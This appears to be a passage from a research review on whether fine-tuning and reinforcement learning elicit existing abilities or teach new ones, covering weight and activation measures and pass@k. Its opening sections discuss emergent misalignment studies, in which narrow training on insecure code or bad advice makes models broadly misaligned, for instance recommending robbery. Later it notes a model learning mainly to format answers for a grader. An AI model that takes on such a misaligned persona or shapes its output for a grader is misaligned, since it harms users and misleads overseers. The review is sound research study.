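In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions online. One dataset used the most upvoted answer to each question, and another used the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Human authorship therefore doesn't seem to be what kept Vetter and colleagues' documents from causing it. Zhang and colleagues' examples were already in question-and-answer form, which may explain the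 difference. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly good, so bad content can't easily explain all of the misalignment.

### Breadth from damage

Fine-tuning might instead erode the model's existing alignment, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues happens with narrow training on insecure code. In that case, the harmful answers could still come from pretraining, but fine-tuning would only remove what held them back, without selecting a persona.

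Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. If fine-tuning had only removed the effects of later training, the two versions should have behaved much alike, but the correlation between their scores averaged only about 0.3 on the larger question sets.

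In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose another kind of damage. They asked models to answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. It also became less consistent when answering repeatedly as the same character. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after the harmful training, especially in the final layers.

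Costa and Vicente conclude that the model became worse at keeping characters distinct. Fine-tuning would then have created this change rather than brought out a trait the model already had. However, training on secure code caused much of the same instability. GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose to 48%, and the consistency of the four models they tested fell by an average of 60%, compared with 75% after insecure code. They also accept that a model could shift toward a bad persona and get worse at keeping characters distinct at the same time.

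The timing of the misalignment gives some support to the damage explanation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. But a persona may grow stronger before it changes a model's answers. When 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw more activity in the toxic persona feature, although the misalignment score was still zero.

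### Breadth from similarity or a simple rule

Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured each test prompt's distance from the center of the training prompts in the original model's activations. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to that center tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

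When they instead told the original models to act evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to a general evil persona. The result doesn't rule out a persona that is stronger on some prompts than on others. The misalignment rate of Nadaf's model also varied by question, from zero on some to nearly half on others.

An experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single shared persona. They found the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from another copy of the same original model, which had been trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Nadaf found a common direction in three models trained separately, but all on bad advice, so that finding leaves open whether training on code uses the same direction.

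Li and colleagues' results suggest that what the original model treats as similar matters, but new behaviors can spread through those similarities as well as old ones. Suppose a developer trains the chemistry model to end every answer with an invented word, such as "blorp", and it starts ending history answers the same way. The change would be broad even though fine-tuning had taught the model the word. Breadth is better evidence of elicitation when the model does something the examples didn't contain, such as recommending robbery, than when it repeats the trained behavior in more contexts.

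*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual scores can combine misbehavior the model already showed, ordinary generalization within the training domain, and spread to other domains. A developer should subtract the model's pre-fine-tuning score and separately report results on questions close to the training data.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used controlled pretraining to study arbitrary rules. Each task had two possible answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They pretrained a small model on both answers, trained it to prefer one, and then fine-tuned it to give the other on one task in one domain. The new preference spread to other domains, although neither answer was related to villains or harm.

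On the hardest task, earlier exposure affected how far the change spread. When the second kind of answer made up 32.5% of the pretraining data, the model switched to it in about 7% of cases in other domains, compared with 15% when it made up all of the data. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. No version left the second kind of answer out of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether a completely new rule would spread too. Leaving it out would directly test whether broad change points to something already present.

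### When the change stays narrow

If narrow training produces only a narrow change, that isn't evidence that it taught the model something new. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Training a LoRA adapter led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, while training all the weights led to them 0.3% of the time. Both runs started from the same model, so the difference doesn't show that a misaligned persona was present before one run and absent before the other.

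The form of the examples can also limit the spread. When Li and colleagues changed the format but not the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A change may also look narrow only because the test uses the wrong questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and colleagues in which adding harmless data kept general tests from detecting misalignment, but the misalignment remained on prompts resembling the original training.

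### Dispositions and skills

Emergent misalignment is mainly evidence about a model's dispositions, or what it tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. GPT-4o could write a villain's dialogue before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, so it needed no new knowledge to recommend a bank robbery, only a greater tendency to answer as a villain would. Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss on the MMLU exam questions in their misaligned models, so a model's dispositions can change a lot while its measured knowledge stays about the same.

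Broad improvement can still be evidence that a skill was already present, as when unlocking one password-locked ability unlocked others. If training on acids makes the chemistry model better at naming boiling points, it can't have learned those facts from the examples. But the model might also have learned a new method that works on many kinds of problem, such as checking units, so an improvement in physics and engineering could be both broad and new.

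The difference matters for judging danger. Fine-tuning on wrong answers might make the chemistry model answer when asked how to make a nerve agent, but if it lacks the necessary chemistry knowledge, its answer will still be wrong.

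## Do changes in weights and activations reveal new learning?

Researchers can also compare a model's weights and activations before and after fine-tuning, instead of its answers. Suppose the chemistry model's score rose from 40% to 85% while its weights and activations hardly changed. The model gained its knowledge in pretraining, which moved every weight away from a random starting value, so a slight further change seems too small to add a whole subject. A developer might therefore conclude that fine-tuning brought out chemistry the model already knew.

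The usual measures of how much a model changed can give conflicting results for the same training run, so a conclusion about new learning may depend on the measure chosen. Such conclusions are tempting because anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare them.

### Four measures of change

Relative weight distance compares the size of the change with the size of the original weights:

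distance = ‖*W*_after − *W*_before‖ / ‖*W*_before‖

The bars mean squaring every number in the table of weights, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If every weight grows by 2%, the distance is 0.02.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the activations *h* that the two models compute for the same input:

cosine = (*h*_before · *h*_after) / (‖*h*_before‖ × ‖*h*_after‖)

It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

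Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the activations for different inputs relate to one another. With 1,000 chemistry questions, a developer subtracts the average activations from each question's activations, then takes the dot product of every pair of questions. The results fill a 1,000 by 1,000 table, *K*. CKA is the cosine similarity between the table from before fine-tuning and the one from after:

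CKA = (*K*_before · *K*_after) / (‖*K*_before‖ × ‖*K*_after‖)

If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations would fall, but CKA would stay at 1 because the activations for different questions would keep the same relations to one another.

Finally, researchers can split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, as Wang and colleagues did to find the toxic persona, and count how many active features the two models share:

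overlap = features active in both / features active in either

If each model has 10 active features and they share 8, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Researchers can also calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of feature strengths.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. They pretrained one model to count letters in a string, almost always the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* appeared exactly one more time than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

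Jain and colleagues took a model that could count the letter a and fine-tuned it on a new task at a low learning rate. Removing 5 to 15 neurons afterward made the model count a's again and lowered its score on the new task. A probe could also still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. They call the small, local change made by this fine-tuning a wrapper.

They found something similar in models that write simple stories. They trained a model that could write plot twists to stop writing them, then trained it to start again. At the start of this last stage, one version of the model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 training steps, the first model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Because both started at the same rate, the first model's faster improvement is good evidence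 that it had kept its old ability.

But an old ability can survive while fine-tuning adds a new one. A model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned to count them properly, as long as the learning rate was higher and the add-one shortcut sometimes failed in the training data. The wrapper finding therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the model.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed old abilities for much longer. They pretrained models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but could still interpret them in context until they had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. Their internal representations of those rules began to change only at that point.

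The fine-tuning text contained no new rules, so this late change didn't come from learning any. Luo and colleagues attribute it to noise that builds up over many weight updates. In their experiments, halving the learning rate would roughly double the time before behavior changed, but quadruple the time before the representations did. A large change in activations can therefore result from long training alone.

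### One training run, two verdicts

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on four separate tasks. The table compares two measures for the copy trained on 2,000 examples of logical reasoning.

| Layer, out of 26 | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
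| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

A developer who saw only the activations might call this elicitation, while one who saw only the features might call it new learning.

Part of the disagreement arises because a high cosine similarity can suggest a smaller change than there is. If two activation vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% of that length. The autoencoder also ignores any feature below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and fine-tuning lowers a feature's strength from 1.1 to 0.9, its recorded strength drops from 1.1 to zero, so a small shift in the activations can look like a large change in features.

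The autoencoder may exaggerate the change for another reason. It learned to describe the original model's activations, and may describe the fine-tuned model's less accurately. It also has a fixed list of features from the original model, so it can only describe a new feature in terms of old ones. The low similarity of 0.557 shows that the mixture of features changed, but not that the model learned a new feature.

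CKA can also make a model look almost unchanged. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B. CKA between the two stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to roughly 0.94 in the last layer.

### Do the parts that change most matter most?

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the assumption that the gain from fine-tuning comes from the layers that changed most. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to judge sentiment, answer questions and translate, using two datasets for each task.

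To find which parts of the network mattered, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model on normal inputs and on versions with the key words masked. They scored each connection between two parts by how much its signal differed between the two runs, multiplied by how sensitive the model's answer was to that signal. As a check, they replaced the signals on the 400 highest-scoring connections with those from the masked input. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they did the same to 400 random connections.

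The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is only weakly correlated with causal importance.

The result could fit elicitation, because a fine-tuned model may rely mainly on parts that pretraining built. But the scores show which parts the finished model uses, not which changes improved it. A slight change to an important layer might account for the whole gain.

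Zhao and colleagues tested more directly where training helps, and found that the layers that changed most were not the most useful ones to train. The last layers changed most in their models, but OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on grade-school math with LoRA adapters trained on the middle layers alone, compared with 28% with adapters on every layer. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers worked less well.

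### Which features reinforcement learning changed

Counting changes reveals little about what they do, but researchers can look at individual features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The autoencoder could also pick up features that appeared only during reinforcement learning.

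Most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. The ones that weakened responded more to the problem's content, such as its objects and units, and to connecting phrases.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations without training it. They scored its answers twice, once requiring the format that earned rewards in training and once accepting any format.

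| Model | Correct, required format | Correct, any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. Both interventions mainly got the model to put its answers where the grader would find them. Adding random directions didn't have the same effect, which is good evidence that the features caused the change in format.

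Longer training also made the model somewhat better at solving the problems. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, it got 40.8% of them right in any format, while the original model got 30.0% in the same comparison. Its score in the required format rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, but perfect formatting alone would have raised that score only to about 30%.

That improvement could still be elicitation. The base version of a related model solved all 29 problems that reinforcement learning had fixed when it was given 64 attempts at each. Worked examples in the prompt also raised a base model's score on grade-school math from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. But on the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised its score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. Some of the remaining gap may be new learning, or a better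 prompt might have closed it.

Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model used for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its score on grade-school math from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 1 point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34.

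They suggest that the model has to keep these features active while it works through a problem, which the trained model did and the base model didn't. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to keep them active, or the researchers may have activated the features incorrectly. The autoencoder also missed about half the variation in the activations, so it could have missed new features.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights

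Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning brings out what a model already knew while SFT teaches it something new.

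But the training data seems to matter more than the method. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Only 7.7% stayed the same in another model trained on preferences between responses unlike its own, a method they count as reinforcement learning. A model needs less adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write. That makes elicitation more plausible, but the grammar model also learned its new shortcuts by training on its own attempts.

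Many weights can also change even when most stay the same. In the 7-billion-parameter model where 68.5% of the weights were unchanged, the other 31.5% is about 2.2 billion weights. The updates to four of the models also had nearly full rank, unlike the low-rank updates of a LoRA adapter.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many weights appear unchanged partly because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in the bfloat16 format, in which the next number above 1.0 is about 1.008. If training moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.002, the stored value is still 1.0. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, more changes became large enough to store, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

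Training tended to visibly change the same weights in five models that had the same starting point but different data and algorithms. These changes tended to fall outside the principal weights, which contribute most to the strongest directions in each table of weights. SFT changed the principal weights more. Rounding doesn't explain where the changes occurred, and a developer might take the shared pattern as a sign that every run had switched on the same existing ability.

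Another experiment, by Zhu and colleagues, makes that interpretation doubtful. They rotated some of a model's weight matrices in a way that left its outputs the same, then repeated the reinforcement learning. In the rotated layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those changed in the original run no more than expected by chance. The model had the same abilities before both runs, so the location of the changes depended on how its weights were arranged.

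### Small edits and large ones

Those rotations also show that a large change in weights can leave a network's output the same. A simpler example is to double all the weights in one table and halve those in the next. If the second table directly multiplies the first one's output, the results don't change, even though the relative weight distance is 1.0 for the first table and 0.5 for the second.

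A new fact, by contrast, can take very little change. Suppose a table *W* receives a list of numbers *k* that stands for a compound, and should output a list *v* that stands for its boiling point. This edit makes it do so:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / ‖*k*‖²

The edit has rank 1 and doesn't affect any input at right angles to *k*. For a typical random 4,096 by 4,096 table, if the correction *v* − *Wk* is as long as the table's usual output, the relative weight distance is about 1/64, or 1.6%. The output for that compound could change completely, while activations averaged over thousands of other inputs would show almost no change. In a real model, the edit would also disturb some related compounds, as the realistic place names did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

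### What to compare the change with

The distance between a model before and after fine-tuning is hard to interpret until the developer knows how much it depends on the training procedure. To find out, they can repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed, learning rate and order of examples. If these runs reach the same score but end up at very different distances from the original model, the distance reflects the training procedure more than what the model learned.

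*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both were then trained identically on all ten digits.

In 16 of the pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, but CKA between them averaged only about 0.86. In a longer experiment with five pairs, CKA was about 0.81 after 50,000 steps of identical training. These are tiny image networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of language models. Still, the order of training alone made these networks differ more than fine-tuning changed any layer of OLMo2-32B in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

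For the chemistry model, a developer would also need two comparison runs. In the first, they could fine-tune a copy on 1,000 questions it already answers reliably, with the same format and number of steps, so that there is little to learn. In the second, they should use a model from controlled pretraining that can read the questions but has never seen the chemistry, so that what it learns is certainly new. If all three runs change the weights and activations by similar amounts, the measure can't separate elicitation from teaching. It might be able to if the run with new chemistry produces a much larger change than the other two.

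The developer can then test whether a change matters by restoring the original weights one layer at a time, or by blocking a direction in the activations during training, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. If restoring one layer lowers the score from 85% to 40%, the gain depended on the change to that layer. That layer may have stored new chemistry knowledge, or it may have passed on knowledge that earlier layers already contained. The developer would still need to run the same test on the model that lacked that knowledge.

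## Does the base model's best of many samples set a ceiling?

Researchers can compare a model's outputs before and after training. They sample the base model many times on each problem and check whether it ever gets the right answer. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, they conclude that training only made right answers more common. If not, they conclude that the trained model learned something new.

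Most of this work is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model trains on its own attempts, so the best of those attempts might limit what it can learn to do.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a hard chemistry problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%.

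Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers and count the correct ones, *c*. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use an unbiased estimator from earlier work on code generation:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%. The simpler method would give 1 − 0.75², or 44%. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

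The base model may get one of its many samples right by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, so the test is useless for the chemistry model's multiple-choice questions. Guessing can also succeed on the AIME exam, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

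### Why training might only reweight the base model

There is a mathematical reason to expect a ceiling. Many reinforcement learning methods reward right answers and penalize the model for drifting from the base model. For a single problem, they look for the probabilities *p*(*y*) of the possible answers *y* that maximize

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for an answer, *p*₀(*y*) is its probability under the base model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures the drift.

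At the best *p*, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This is true only if *r*(*y*) − β ln[*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)] is the same for every answer, which gives

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) works through the algebra, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other set of probabilities does as well. The result is an old one. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

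Training therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A right answer that starts at a probability of 0.1% rises to about 96%, but one that starts at 10⁻⁹ rises only to about 0.002%, or one attempt in 45,000.

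The formula is a weaker limit than it looks, though. It treats each problem separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on one problem can change its answers to another. The penalty may also be weak or absent, and Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared training algorithms. The practical limit is then what the model samples during training. If it makes eight attempts at a problem, a right answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up about 0.8% of the time. If the probability is 10⁻⁹, the right answer practically never turns up, so training can't reward it.

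### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

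They also followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

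The model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. On the new problems, it solved about 43 fewer than the base model at *k* = 256, which is too many to explain by a few lucky samples. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's didn't close this kind of gap.

Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in models trained this way comes from the base model and stays within its limits.

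Their results also show that the test can detect a gain when a teacher supplies one. A model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model as *k* grew.

Studies from 2026 found the same pattern. In Du and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning fixed 29 grade-school math problems, all of which the base model solved within 64 attempts. Most were near misses. The base model was already right in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, and its pass@16 was 91%.

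*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a small test of Qwen3-14B on 30 math problems. After 200 steps of training, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is weak evidence, since it amounts to solving 19 problems instead of 20. The more informative result is that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the original had missed, which led Verma to cancel a longer training run. But ten problems are few, and Verma describes the result as decisive only for that set-up.

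Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that, across the benchmarks they combined, more questions went from having verified correct answers to having none after RLVR than went the other way. Some trained models' wording became less predictable, yet their final answers became more alike. Varied wording is therefore a poor guide to how many problems a model can solve.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

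A base model may reach some of its right answers through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On grade-school math, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

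Even a careful reader can be too generous when judging whether a solution is correct. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution reaches the right answer, 73. The method in that last step was sound, so whether the solution should count depends on how strict the reader is.

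Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that such cases distort the comparison. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. For example, if a model gets the right answer in 1% of attempts but reasons soundly in only a tenth of those, its pass@256 is about 92% and its CoT-Pass@256 is about 23%.

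One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the study combined these judgments by a strict rule, a lenient rule and a majority vote, reporting results for each. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k. On the new measure, which used the judgments, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every *k* on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

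The advantage didn't appear on every benchmark. On two easier ones, the base model reasoned correctly within a few attempts, which left little to improve. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training didn't help. The judge can also make mistakes and could favor the tidier style of a trained model, although the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, sound attempts receive more reward than average, so training makes them more common. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still had flaws.

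This is strong evidence that pass@k exaggerates what some base models can do. It is weaker evidence of new learning, because the explanation depends on the model already producing some sound reasoning for training to reinforce. The base model also scored above zero on the new measure.

### Training that goes past the base model

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning can exceed the ceiling comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarize it, long training can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. Verma lists the method's main ingredients as more training steps, a wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, the model that training penalizes drift from. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team suggested earlier experiments had stopped too soon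 and stayed within one subject, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

The resets matter because each one makes the current model the new *p*₀ in the formula, so the next round of training can multiply the probabilities again. With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, two full rounds would raise an answer's probability from 10⁻⁹ to about 33%. The model would still have to produce that answer during the first round to be rewarded for it directly. A variety of tasks might help, if practice on easier problems makes the answer to a harder one less rare.

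Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found gains and losses in the same model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems. Its pass@1024 fell on most math benchmarks but rose from 34.0% to 51.0% on BoxNet, a planning task that it hadn't trained on and had rarely solved before. Its pass@1 on that task rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the change on one programming benchmark, so reinforcement learning doesn't consistently widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve given many samples.

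They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, fewer than the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 for that question. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is faster.

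Sixteen samples are too few to show that those strategies are new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would not appear in 16 solutions 44% of the time. The base model also used binary search on another question, so it knew the technique. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k at a fixed *k* without adding new ones. For example, if training lifts a success rate from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. So elicitation alone can produce a gain at large *k*.

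In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to address cases where the model never samples a correct answer. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

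They first sampled each training problem up to 256 times to measure how hard it was for the model. They then chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, half just inside it and half just outside, and fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a teacher. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this three-stage cycle three times with five models.

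On average, the new training raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed a test problem 256 times, the new training made 226 solvable, far too many to attribute to luck on one or two problems.

The teacher's solutions added outside information, so the improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The solutions were for training problems rather than test problems, but they could still have taught a method or made an existing one easier to use. The original models' scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge difficult mathematics, got only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt. If the test cut off long answers or failed to parse them, some of the improvement may have come from shorter or better-formatted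 solutions.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the model's pretraining. For example, the grammar model failed in all 1,024 attempts before fine-tuning but solved problems within 16 attempts afterward.

### Models that use tools

More attempts may not make up for a worse sequence of actions. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model with a search tool has to look up the director first and then search for that name. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore limit both the number of attempts, *k*, and the number of searches in each attempt, *T*.

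They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, one with reinforcement learning and one with SFT on worked examples. The table shows how many of 100 new questions of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where they had no search tool.

| Questions | Original model | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
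|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the questions in the last row, the original model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% compared with 33.5%. The model trained with reinforcement learning overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead kept growing up to 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend what a tool-using model is able to do.

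The evidence is weak. The four-question lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If each of those six had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, three questions changed in each direction. The comparison with SFT is more convincing, since the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, while the SFT model solved only one that the other missed.

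Zhai and colleagues also say that the original model couldn't have answered the newly solved questions in any number of attempts. Its 64 failures can't establish that, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. They explain the gains as a shift toward search strategies the model already had and toward better use of what it found. Neither model gained much from more than two searches, so the trained model hadn't learned to carry out longer chains of searches.

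### What more samples can't settle

No number of failures proves that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all of 1,024 attempts 36% of the time. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, therefore take "unsolved" to mean only that a limited search found no solution. After they trained models on the models' own correct answers to logic questions, the models also solved some held-out questions that eight samples per question had failed to solve. Sampling also misses some knowledge that probes can detect. *Inside-Out* used probes to identify facts that a model never wrote in 1,000 attempts.

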